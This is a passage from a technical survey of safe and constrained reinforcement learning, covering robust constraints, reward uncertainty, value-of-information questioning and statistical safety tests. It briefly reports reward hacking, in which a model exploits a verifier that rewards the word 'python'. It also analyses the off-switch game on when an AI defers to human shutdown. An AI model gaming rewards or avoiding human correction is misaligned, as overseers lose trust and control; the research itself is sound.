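All of these except CV-OPS keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode. MA-OPS has the lowest bound even though it allows arbitrary rewards, which are harder to learn from. Its advantage shrinks for long episodes, because its main term grows with the cube of the episode length, while DOPE+'s grows with the power 5/2. MA-OPS has no advantage if the starting margin is close to ρ.

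The factors left out of the table are large. For a task with ten steps, a hundred states (counted separately for each step), two actions, a starting margin of 1 and a largest margin of 3, the bound on the search is about 670,000 episodes, even with all constants set to 1. The regret bound stays above the largest possible regret until about episode 8 million, so it gives no assurance about reward in a shorter run. The safety guarantee still holds from the first episode in a run of any length.

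### Why safe learning costs reward

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm with this safety guarantee can improve on the regret of MA-OPS by more than logarithmic factors. The proof uses two pairs of environments that a learner has trouble telling apart.

In the first pair of environments, the highest-reward action has an expected cost at the limit in one and about 1/√T above it in the other. T observations are too few to distinguish the two reliably, so to be safe in both, the learner has to offset a possible excess of 1/√T in every episode. It can do this if, with probability about 1/(ρ√T), it takes a lower-reward action with slack ρ. Over T episodes, it takes that action about √T/ρ times, and it loses reward by doing so even in the environment where the highest-reward action is safe and no offset is needed.

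The second pair of environments has two profitable actions, and the environments differ in which one has the large margin ρ. A policy that is safe in both can give these actions a total probability of only about d/ρ, because the baseline's slack d must cover a possible excess of about ρ. Each trial of these actions provides information in proportion to ρ², so an average episode provides about (d/ρ) × ρ² = dρ. The learner therefore needs about 1/(dρ) episodes before it can safely favour either action, and it loses reward in nearly all of them.

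Stradi and colleagues had already shown that the √T/ρ part applies even to algorithms that allow some violation, as long as total violation grows more slowly than √T. Only the second part is specific to learners that must be safe from the start.

Strict constraints also require more training episodes when the agent has to be safe only after training. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026), an agent can learn a policy with reward within ε of the best and a small violation in about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same order as without constraints. Learning a policy with no violation takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ is the feasibility margin. With ten steps per episode and a margin of 1, that is a hundred times as many. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit to each step separately, but it also permits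 violations during exploration.

### When the costs change after all

S-OPS and MA-OPS average all past observations of a cost, which is valid only while the cost's distribution stays fixed. Suppose the agent has run the machine slow on 100,000 days at no cost, and wear then raises the cost of a slow day to 0.2. After another 100,000 slow days, the average is still only 0.1. The error allowance has shrunk to 0.02, so the pessimistic estimate is 0.12, well below the true cost. The agent would exceed the limit without detecting it, because neither algorithm tests for change.

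If a designer expects wear or knows that the simulator is inaccurate, it makes sense to allow for a range of dynamics from the start. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an *uncertainty set* as the set of all transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. A *robust constrained MDP* requires a policy to meet the limit for every member of such a set U:

maximise min over P in U of E_P[total reward] subject to max over P in U of E_P[total cost] ≤ α.

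Like a robust constrained MDP, S-OPS uses a set of plausible dynamics. Its set shrinks as data arrive, while the set in a robust constrained MDP usually stays as the designer chose it.

The extra protection reduces reward. Suppose a fast day makes the machine overheat with probability q, and only overheating incurs the cost of 1. Tests suggest that q is 0.5, but the engineer wants the limit of 0.3 to hold for any q from 0.5 to 0.8. A policy designed for q = 0.5 runs fast 60% of the time and earns 0.76 a day, but its expected cost would be 0.48 if q were 0.8. The robust policy runs fast 37.5% of the time and earns 0.625 a day. If q is 0.5, the robust policy earns 0.135 a day less than the other policy and uses less than two thirds of the allowed cost. If wear raises q to 0.9, which is outside the set, the robust policy's expected cost is 0.34, which exceeds the limit.

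Most methods assume that the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that the worst case can be chosen independently for each state and action. This makes it practical to calculate a policy's worst-case cost, but it can be too cautious. For example, a delivery robot may face either ice outdoors or a freshly washed floor indoors, but a rectangular set would also include the case where it faces both.

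### Why a price on cost no longer suffices

Primal-dual methods combine the reward and the cost, weighted by a multiplier, into a single reward. This does not work in a robust problem, because the dynamics that are worst for the reward may differ from those that are worst for the cost. The two worst cases may therefore not occur together in any one environment.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, home and away. The agent earns 1 for each step at home, and the constraint requires a minimum number of visits away. Each step counts half as much as the one before. When the agent tries to leave home, it succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%, and it always returns on the next step. The worst case for the reward is a 75% chance of leaving, but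 the worst case for the constraint is a 25% chance.

If the discounted number of visits must be at least 1/9, the best policy that chooses afresh at each step tries to leave 47% of the time and earns 1.700. The best Lagrange multiplier for the constraint gives a value of 1.727. *Strong duality*, the equality of these two values that holds in ordinary constrained MDPs, therefore fails. Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a requirement of 1, which is infeasible because no policy can guarantee more than 2/9.

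The gap depends on how the agent may randomise. If it tosses a fair coin once, before the run, and then either always stays or always tries to leave, it meets the requirement in the worst case and earns exactly 1.727. Ma and colleagues mention earlier work that recovers strong duality with a different set of policies, and they note that primal-dual methods may still converge when there is a gap. However, the usual proof that these methods work no longer applies.

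*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) identifies a second obstacle. Algorithms usually improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most. In a robust problem, the gradients for reward and cost come from different dynamics and can cancel out, leaving the algorithm stuck at a poor policy.

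### Algorithms for robust constraints

Kitamura and colleagues proposed an algorithm that follows one gradient at a time. It sets a target for the objective, reduces either the shortfall from that target or the constraint violation, whichever is larger, and adjusts the target by bisection. They presented it as the first method guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, but the paper now opens with an erratum stating that this main result is incorrect.

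A later paper, *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), explains why with an example that has three states, two actions and two possible dynamics. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, compared with 0.1 for always taking the first. Yet every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, because a change that lowers the cost under one of the dynamics raises it under the other. A gradient method that starts at this policy therefore stays near it.

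They also proved that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard even with a rectangular set, and so is deciding whether any policy meets all the limits. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. A designer can still check a particular policy, because its worst-case cost under a rectangular set is practical to calculate. A policy that passes the check is safe throughout the set, whether or not a better one exists. Gradient methods remain reliable in some special cases, such as when the dynamics are known and only the costs are uncertain.

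General algorithms therefore have to weaken the guarantee or add assumptions. RRPO, a method by Ma and colleagues, weakens the guarantee. When a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance, RRPO improves that constraint. When the reward has fallen too far below the best level recorded so far, it improves the reward. Otherwise it saves the policy and updates the record. After T updates, the lost reward and the permitted violation are both of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. The second term does not shrink with more training, so the guarantee is weakest when the dynamics are most uncertain. Ma and colleagues added this term after discussion during peer review exposed an error in their first version.

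An experiment with RRPO used a small grid world in which the agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The floor was slippery during testing but not during training. RRPO learned a longer path away from the obstacles. A similar method without robustness learned the shortest path, which risks violating the constraint when the agent slips.

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, made stronger assumptions. Their algorithm, RNPG, reduces whichever is larger, a scaled-down objective cost or the worst violation, without the repeated halving. They proved that it finds a policy with no violation, and within ε of the best, in on the order of 1/(ξ²ε²) updates, where ξ is the best policy's slack, which the designer must know. In the two-speed machine and many other constrained problems, the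 best policy uses the whole allowance, so ξ is zero and the theorem does not apply. A second theorem does not require slack, but it allows a violation of up to ε and needs about 1/ε⁴ updates. Both theorems also assume that one policy is best from every starting state. Unless P = NP, the hardness result implies that some of these assumptions exclude the difficult cases.

RNPG did well in experiments without being given ξ. In a simulated river with six states, where deeper water is more dangerous, it found a policy within the limit, while the 2024 algorithm did not. RNPG took 49 seconds, and the 2024 algorithm took 191 to 290. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) extends robust constraints to tasks that run indefinitely, where the limit applies to the long-run average cost.

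A fixed uncertainty set describes other people poorly because they react to what the agent does. When a car merges into a busy lane, for example, other drivers may speed up or block it. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) model such reactions as the actions of an opponent who helps determine the next state. Their agent learns the dynamics from data, and they prove that its regret and positive violation are sublinear, so it may still be unsafe while it learns. The violation bound covers only the opponent's behaviour that the algorithm selected in each episode, which need not be the worst possible. The regret bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps and is about 250 million for ten steps when all the smoothness constants in the theorem are set to 1.

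## Mathematical treatments of an uncertain reward

S-OPS and MA-OPS are cautious about costs and dynamics, but they assume that the observed reward is what the designer wants. The observed reward is often only an approximation, because a programmer may forget a case, a sensor may fail, or a model trained on people's ratings may predict their preferences wrongly. How an agent should act then depends on what is wrong with the reward and on whether the agent can learn more about the intended one.

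### Noise, error and ambiguity

Some observed rewards are simply noisy, too high on one occasion and too low on the next. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey such errors in verifiers, which are programs that mark a language model's answers right or wrong during training. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻, whatever else the answer contains. The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

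J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones receive the incorrect reward, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7, so training still favours right answers but usually takes longer.

Reward errors that the agent can trigger do not average out. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this verifier answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate verifier.

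Even a small systematic error in the reward can lead to the worst possible policy. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example with three states. The agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the starting state, then passes through a middle state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal worth 20, and returns to the start. The best policy earns about 0.19 a step. Suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there forever now scores 1 a step, while the correct policy scores only 0.21. The true reward for staying is −1 a step, which is the lowest any policy can earn.

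*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that an agent cannot correct errors in the rewards it observes without some assumption about those errors. For any true reward function R with values between 0 and 1, the opposite function 1 − R can produce the same observations if the errors are also reversed. Whatever a policy earns over t steps under one function, it earns t minus that amount under the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible. To obtain positive results, the paper assumes a limit on how many states give false rewards, and that the designer may have ensured that some states give true ones.

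With such an assumption, the agent can narrow the possibilities to a set of candidate reward functions, perhaps with a probability for each. The agent is still uncertain which candidate is right, even if its observations contain no noise.

### Why expected reward hides the uncertainty

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder. Option A is to delete the old files, which is equally likely to be worth 10 (if the user meant that) or −8 (if not). Option B is to list the old files, which is worth 0.5 either way. The average value of A is 1, so an assistant that maximises expected reward deletes the files, just as it would if A were certain to be worth 1.

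Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds for any MDP with known dynamics. Let f_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less if the task discounts them. If r is the true reward function, the policy's value is

V_r(π) = sum over s and a of f_π(s, a) · r(s, a).

The visit counts do not depend on r, so averaging over the agent's beliefs changes only the rewards:

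E_r[V_r(π)] = sum over s and a of f_π(s, a) · E[r(s, a)].

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the average reward function. The policy with the highest expected value is therefore the best policy for the average reward function, however much the candidate reward functions differ.

The proof assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. If the agent can ask the user first, its choice can depend on the answer, and the average reward function no longer contains all the information the agent needs.

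### What a question is worth

If the user answers truthfully, the assistant deletes the files when deleting them is worth 10 and lists them otherwise. Its expected reward is (10 + 0.5)/2 = 5.25, compared with 1 without asking. The difference of 4.25 is the *value of information*, and asking is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than that.

An unreliable answer is worth less. If it is right 80% of the time, a "yes" raises the expected value of deleting to 6.4, and a "no" lowers it to −4.4. The assistant's expected reward is then (6.4 + 0.5)/2 = 3.45, so the answer is worth 2.45. An answer that is right only 52% of the time reduces the uncertainty slightly but is worth nothing, because the assistant would delete the files even after a "no".

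This is why Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object to choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty. Their assistant uses a language model to propose possible intentions, simulate the user's answers and estimate the reward of acting on each answer. It asks only if

expected value after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

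In a household planning task with simulated users, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

The value of acting now may include the chance of a later correction. Suppose the assistant moves the files to a recycle bin, and having to restore them reduces the user's reward by 1. The user needs to restore them only half the time, while asking first reduces the reward by 1 every time, so acting first is better. If deletion is permanent, the assistant should ask.

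*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the same reasoning to human oversight. A robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the assistant proposes the deletion and the user can block it, which gives a value of 0. Acting directly is worth 1, while deferring is worth 5 if the user always decides correctly. If the user decides correctly with probability q, deferring is worth 9q − 4, so it is better than acting only when q is above about 56%. Deferring also takes the user's time, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

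Offering several options can have a similar effect. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by drawing n actions from it, taking the reward of the best one under each candidate reward function, and averaging these rewards. If the assistant prepares two independent proposals and the user picks the better one, the best policy proposes deletion 53% of the time and earns about 3.0, compared with 1 for always proposing deletion. The score depends on the maximum of several rewards, so it can't be calculated from the average reward function alone. This objective suits a system whose user can choose among drafts, but not a robot that has to act once.

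### Rules for an agent that cannot ask

When asking is impossible or impractical, the agent needs another reason to account for the uncertainty. Let R be the set of candidate reward functions. The table lists five ways to score a policy and the score each gives to the two options.

| Rule | Score of policy π | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | E_r[V_r(π)] | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Worst case | min over r in R of V_r(π) | −8 | 0.5 | B |
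| Minimax regret (lower is better) | max over r in R of [max over π′ of V_r(π′) − V_r(π)] | 8.5 | 9.5 | A |
| Tail risk | average of V_r(π) over the least favourable 10% of beliefs | −8 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | E_r[V_r(π)] − k · SD_r[V_r(π)] | 1 − 9k | 0.5 | A if k is below about 0.056 |

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one in hindsight. Deleting loses 0.5 − (−8) = 8.5 if the user did not want it, and listing loses 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 if the user did. If the assistant may randomise, deleting with probability 0.53 limits the expected loss to about 4.5 in both cases.

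The tail-risk rule depends heavily on the chosen percentage. The assistant picks A only if the tail covers at least 95% of the distribution. The last rule is similarly sensitive, since the two means differ by only 0.5 and A's standard deviation is 9.

Regan and Boutilier introduced minimax regret for MDPs with an uncertain reward in 2009. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes the candidate reward functions by linear inequalities, such as upper and lower bounds on each reward. Later work named the model a *reward-uncertain MDP*, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses the same description. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret to the worst-case rule because the worst-case rule optimizes for the least favourable rewards even where no policy could do better. Minimax regret counts a low reward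 against a policy only if another policy would have earned more.

They also used regret to choose questions. Their program picks a reward that has a wide range and matters to the current policy or its strongest competing policy, then asks whether that reward is above the midpoint of its range. In random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, when the ranges still had 68% of their original total width. Always halving the widest range reduced the total width to 16% but lowered regret more slowly, which again shows that the most informative question isn't always the most useful.

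Exact minimax regret takes too long to compute for large MDPs, so Regan and Boutilier also tested an approximation, with an average error well below 10%. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) extends minimax regret to planning problems where the dynamics may also be uncertain, and represents the possibilities with a set of samples.

### A written reward as evidence

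The rules need a set of candidate reward functions or a probability for each. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) obtains these from the reward function the designer wrote. It treats that function as evidence about what the designer wants, and assumes that the function produces good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind.

In their example, a designer expects a robot to cross dirt and grass and writes a reward for reaching a target while avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer forgot. Let w be a candidate set of weights on the terrain types. Let φ be the average amount of each terrain that the robot crosses in the training environment when it follows the written reward. The probability of w is then

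P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(b w·φ) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the belief before seeing the written reward, and b measures how skilled the designer is. Z(w) accounts for how well the other rewards the designer could have written would have done under w.

Training included no lava, so no policy there could cross it. The evidence is therefore equally probable whatever the weight on lava, and the robot's belief about that weight does not change. If that belief was symmetric around zero, the average weight is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross lava whenever that route is shorter. To avoid this, the robot needs a decision rule that accounts for its uncertainty, as well as the correct uncertainty.

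Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot plan for the worst case over a sample of reward weights. In simulated grid worlds, the robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The task was harder when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

A planner can consider the worst case over a whole path or at each step separately. Suppose one candidate reward function gives −1 for gravel and 0 for sand, and another does the reverse. A path that crosses one patch of each has a worst-case total reward of −1 if the same function applies throughout, but −2 if the worst function may change at each step. The stepwise version is more cautious, like a rectangular set of dynamics. It worked better in tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who suggest that this is because a small sample of weights may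 not contain one candidate that is bad for every terrain.

Worst-case planning also requires a reference point. Suppose the candidate function under which deletion is unwanted gives 100 extra points to both options. This does not change which option is better under that function, but A is now worth 10 or 92 and B is worth 0.5 or 100.5. The worst-case rule switches from B to A. The minimax regret choice stays the same, because the extra points do not change the difference between the options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested several reference points, and the average behaviour in training worked best. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

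### One formula behind several rules

Language-model developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some train several reward models and lower the reward when the models' scores differ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common ways of doing this follow from one formula.

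The formula corresponds to an exponential utility, −e^(−r/β), under which each further unit of reward matters less than the one before. The constant β sets the agent's tolerance for risk. To score an uncertain reward r, find the certain reward c that has the same expected utility:

e^(−c/β) = E[e^(−r/β)], so c = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

Now write r = μ + x, where μ is the mean, and x has mean zero and variance σ². Then:

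1. Taking μ out of the average gives c = μ − β log E[e^(−x/β)].
2. For large β, e^(−x/β) is close to 1 − x/β + x²/(2β²), so its average is about 1 + σ²/(2β²).
3. For small z, log(1 + z) is close to z, so c ≈ μ − σ²/(2β).

If the reward follows a normal distribution, the last line is exact. Otherwise there are further terms for skewness and heavy tails.

The penalty here is on the variance, while the one in the table is on the standard deviation. The difference matters when the designer rescales the reward, because doubling all rewards doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance.

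Option A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 81. The exact formula and the variance penalty both switch to option B when β falls to about 81, but the two differ widely for small β.

| β | Exact score of A | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −2.60 | −3.05 |
| 1 | −7.31 | −39.5 |

The exact score approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case of −8 as β approaches zero. For β below 4.5, the variance penalty gives A a score lower than its worst possible outcome.

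Hahami and colleagues derive the same formula by imagining an adversary who may change the probabilities but pays a price for moving them away from the agent's beliefs:

c = min over Q of {E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q, p)},

where p is the agent's belief and KL is a standard measure of how far Q is from p. At β = 10, the adversary raises the probability that deletion is unwanted from 50% to 86%.

Language-model training already has a constant that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to this constant, which removes the need to tune the variance penalty. They say they do this for simplicity and that the two constants have different roles, so the penalty is a convenient default that the mathematics doesn't require. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% when there are five reward models. For heavy-tailed rewards,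 where the exponential average can be unstable, Hahami and colleagues suggest using tail risk instead.

The designer chooses the pessimistic version to protect against errors in the reward, but the mathematics does not require it. Another derivation in the same paper treats a high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal. It leads to β log E[e^(r/β)], where uncertainty raises the score by about σ²/(2β).

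### The case for and against pessimism

The main argument for pessimism is that maximising an estimated reward favours options whose reward is overestimated. Suppose a hundred poorly tested answers are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5. A well-tested answer worth 1, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1, will usually have a lower estimate. A pessimistic rule that subtracts three standard deviations from each estimate would give the well-tested answer a score of about 0.7 and the best of the others about −0.5.

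In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a guarantee. They train several models on separate parts of the preference data and combine them by a worst-case rule. For finite sets of prompts and answers, they prove that the resulting policy performs comparably to any policy that the data cover well. Without pessimism, a method may do worse than such a policy unless the data cover every policy.

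Pessimism reduces average reward. An assistant that always chooses B earns 500 over a thousand tasks. If each user's wishes are independent, always choosing A earns 1,000 on average and has only about a 4% chance of earning less than 500, so pessimism on each task gives up half the average reward to avoid losses that mostly cancel. But if all thousand tasks come from one user with a fixed preference, A earns either 10,000 or −8,000, because uncertainty about which reward function is right does not average out over repeated decisions. Asking the user a single question is then worth far more than it was for one task, provided that the user's preference does not change.

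Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a cautious robot also avoids good surprises. A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain because it might be lava would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better use of the robot's uncertainty.

The result also depends on which possibilities the designer includes. If the designer adds a 0.1% chance that deletion is worth −100, the mean of A falls only from 1 to 0.9, but its worst-case score falls to −100. The minimax-regret choice switches to B, because A's maximum regret is now 100.5. Leaving out a possibility is more dangerous than adding an unlikely one. If every reward model in a group overrates the same bad answer, the models agree, so the penalty for disagreement is close to zero.

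### Why caution about reward does not limit cost

None of these rules includes a cost limit. Suppose running the two-speed machine fast earns an uncertain reward between 0.7 and 1.3, while running it slow still earns 0.4. Running fast is better even in the worst case, so a pessimistic agent runs the machine fast every day. Its expected cost is then 1, above the limit of 0.3. With greater uncertainty, the agent might run the machine slow, but it would go back to running it fast once it learned that the reward was high.

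Including the cost in the reward with an uncertain weight does not solve the problem, because a pessimistic agent assumes the highest possible weight. With the original rewards, it runs the machine fast every day if that weight is below 0.6 and never runs it fast if the weight is above 0.6.

The agent therefore needs a separate constraint, with its own allowance for uncertainty. Averaging over beliefs hides uncertainty about cost as well as reward. Suppose a fast day costs either 0.2 or 1.8, with equal chance. The average is 1, so running fast 30% of the time appears to meet the limit of 0.3 exactly. But if the true cost is 1.8, the expected cost is 0.54, which exceeds the limit. To stay within the limit in both cases, the agent can run the machine fast on at most one day in six.

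## Statistical safety tests on collected data

When nobody knows the cost of a fast day in advance, an engineer can collect data and test a finished policy before using it. Testing a single policy this way sometimes takes only a few hundred observations. S-OPS needs far more trials, partly because its error ranges must hold for every day of the run at once.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework around such tests. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

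Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns from D, and g measures undesirable behaviour. In a constrained MDP, g can be the policy's expected cost minus the limit, so a positive value means the policy is unsafe. The user chooses g and the permitted failure rate δ, which is often 5%.

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps.

1. Split the data into two parts.
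2. On the first part, choose a candidate policy that should earn a high reward and pass the test.
3. On the second part, calculate an upper confidence bound on g for this candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at or below zero. Otherwise return "no solution found".

Returning "No solution found" counts as safe because the user can usually keep the policy already in place. The design does not suit tasks where no acceptable policy exists yet and the agent has to act.

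Splitting the data matters because a search through many policies tends to find one that looks safe by luck. Suppose a hundred candidates are all slightly over the limit, and a test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the results are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes. Testing only one candidate on fresh data keeps the risk at 5%. Another option is to test all hundred with an error rate of 0.05% each, but such strict tests need more data.

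Splitting the data also has a drawback. *SNPL* (2025), which studies policy choice from noisy experimental data, points out that a policy that appears to meet the requirements on the first part often fails on the second. The user then gets no policy, even if another candidate would have passed.

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before meals, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common. A standard learning algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. In another experiment, the constraint concerned high blood sugar, and each of the 27 available policies either broke it or reduced the reward. The Seldonian algorithm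 returned "no solution found" in every trial.

### What the 5% refers to

The probability in the guarantee comes from randomness in the data. A particular policy is either safe or unsafe, but the algorithm might have returned a different policy from a different sample. If many users each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% of them would receive an unsafe policy.

Even when the chance of returning an unsafe policy is at most 5%, a much larger share of the *returned* policies may be unsafe. If a thousand hospitals run the algorithm, the candidate might be just over the safety limit in 900 of them and pass 5% of the time, so 45 hospitals receive an unsafe policy. In the other hundred, the candidate is safe and passes half the time, so 50 receive a safe one. The 45 unsafe policies reach only 4.5% of all hospitals, within the 5% guarantee, but they make up 47% of the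 95 policies returned. To judge how far to trust a policy that passed, a hospital therefore also needs to know how good the candidates usually are.

The guarantee also covers only one run. Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs, the chance of having returned at least one unsafe policy can be as high as kδ. With monthly updates and δ = 5%, it can reach 60% in a year. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on the framework, adds that after a run returns "no solution found", the next run needs entirely new test data. Retrying on the old data until a candidate passes would again amount to testing many candidates.

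### Testing a forecast

These guarantees assume that the policy will face the same conditions as in the data. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* adapts the design to environments that change. Its method, SPIN, starts with an existing policy that the user considers safe, such as a doctor's prescription. SPIN is designed to replace that policy only when, with 95% confidence, the new one will perform at least as well in future episodes. "Safe" here means no worse than the existing policy, so both policies may do badly without violating the guarantee if a patient's condition deteriorates.

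Like the earlier forecasting method of Chandak and colleagues, SPIN reweights past data to estimate how a candidate would have done in each episode, then extends a curve through the estimates. Suppose the existing policy runs the two-speed machine fast 30% of the time and the candidate would do so 60% of the time. The candidate is twice as likely to choose a fast day, so each fast day's reward counts 0.6/0.3 = 2 times. Each slow day's reward counts 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 times. The average is then

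0.3 × 2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.57 × 0.4 = 0.76,

which is what the candidate would have earned. When an episode has several steps, the ratios multiply. Ten fast choices in a row would have a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a handful of episodes can dominate the estimate. The method also needs a record of how likely the old policy was to take each action, and every action must have had some chance.

SPIN adds a confidence interval for the forecast. Each past episode happened only once, so the noise can't be measured from repeated observations. The noise may also differ from episode to episode, which would invalidate a standard t-test. SPIN therefore uses a *wild bootstrap*. It takes the gap between each estimate and the curve, flips the sign of each gap with probability one half, adds the gaps back to the curve and fits a new curve to the results. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast could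 vary by chance.

The existing policy's future performance is uncertain too. SPIN therefore compares a lower bound for the candidate with an upper bound for the existing policy, and allots half of the permitted error to each bound. If the candidate's lower bound is 0.55, SPIN switches when the existing policy's upper bound is 0.53 but keeps the existing policy when that bound is 0.57, even if the candidate has the better central forecast.

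### How often the forecast test failed

One set of experiments used a simulated recommender system whose users' tastes followed a seasonal cycle. The table compares SPIN with a similar safety test that ignores change and with a version that forecasts but has no safety test. The target for unsafe choices was 5%. Gain is the improvement in reward over the existing policy.

| Speed of change | Unsafe: SPIN | Unsafe: test ignoring change | Unsafe: forecast without test | Gain: SPIN | Gain: test ignoring change |
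|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Forecasting without the safety test was far from safe, so most of the protection came from the test. The test that ignores change did worst at the slowest non-zero rate of change. Faster change made its estimates noisier and its confidence intervals wider, so it replaced the existing policy less often. Slow drift can be more dangerous than fast drift because the data still look consistent enough to justify switching policies.

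SPIN went slightly over its target at the two higher speeds. Its theorem does not rule this out, because the intervals have the correct coverage only as the number of episodes goes to infinity. SPIN also reuses test data in later tests, so it needs less data, but the tests are less independent.

The other domain simulated a diabetes patient whose insulin sensitivity drifted. SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%, and its average gain was similar to that of the test that ignores change, though that test was often unsafe. The results in both domains are averages over 1,000 settings of each algorithm, so they are a better guide to ordinary use than the best-case scores from the earlier forecasting experiments.

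Like the earlier method, SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent does not cause the change. It also assumes that the trend combines a fixed number of known curves, such as sine waves, and that the noise is independent between episodes. A gradual loss of battery capacity might fit these assumptions, but a broken sensor would not. The diabetes simulation can violate the trend assumption, so its results offer some evidence that an approximate fit is enough.

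Assuming that the dynamics change slowly would not be enough, because a policy's performance could still change quickly. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100. If the transition probabilities in each state shift by a total of 0.001 per episode, the paper's bound allows performance to change by up to 9.9 per episode. At that rate, performance could go from one end of its range to the other in about 20 episodes, and past results would be of little use for predicting the next one.

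### Testing a language model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian design to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. HC-RLHF adds a final test and makes the training constraint stricter, so that the candidate is more likely to pass. During training it requires

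mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

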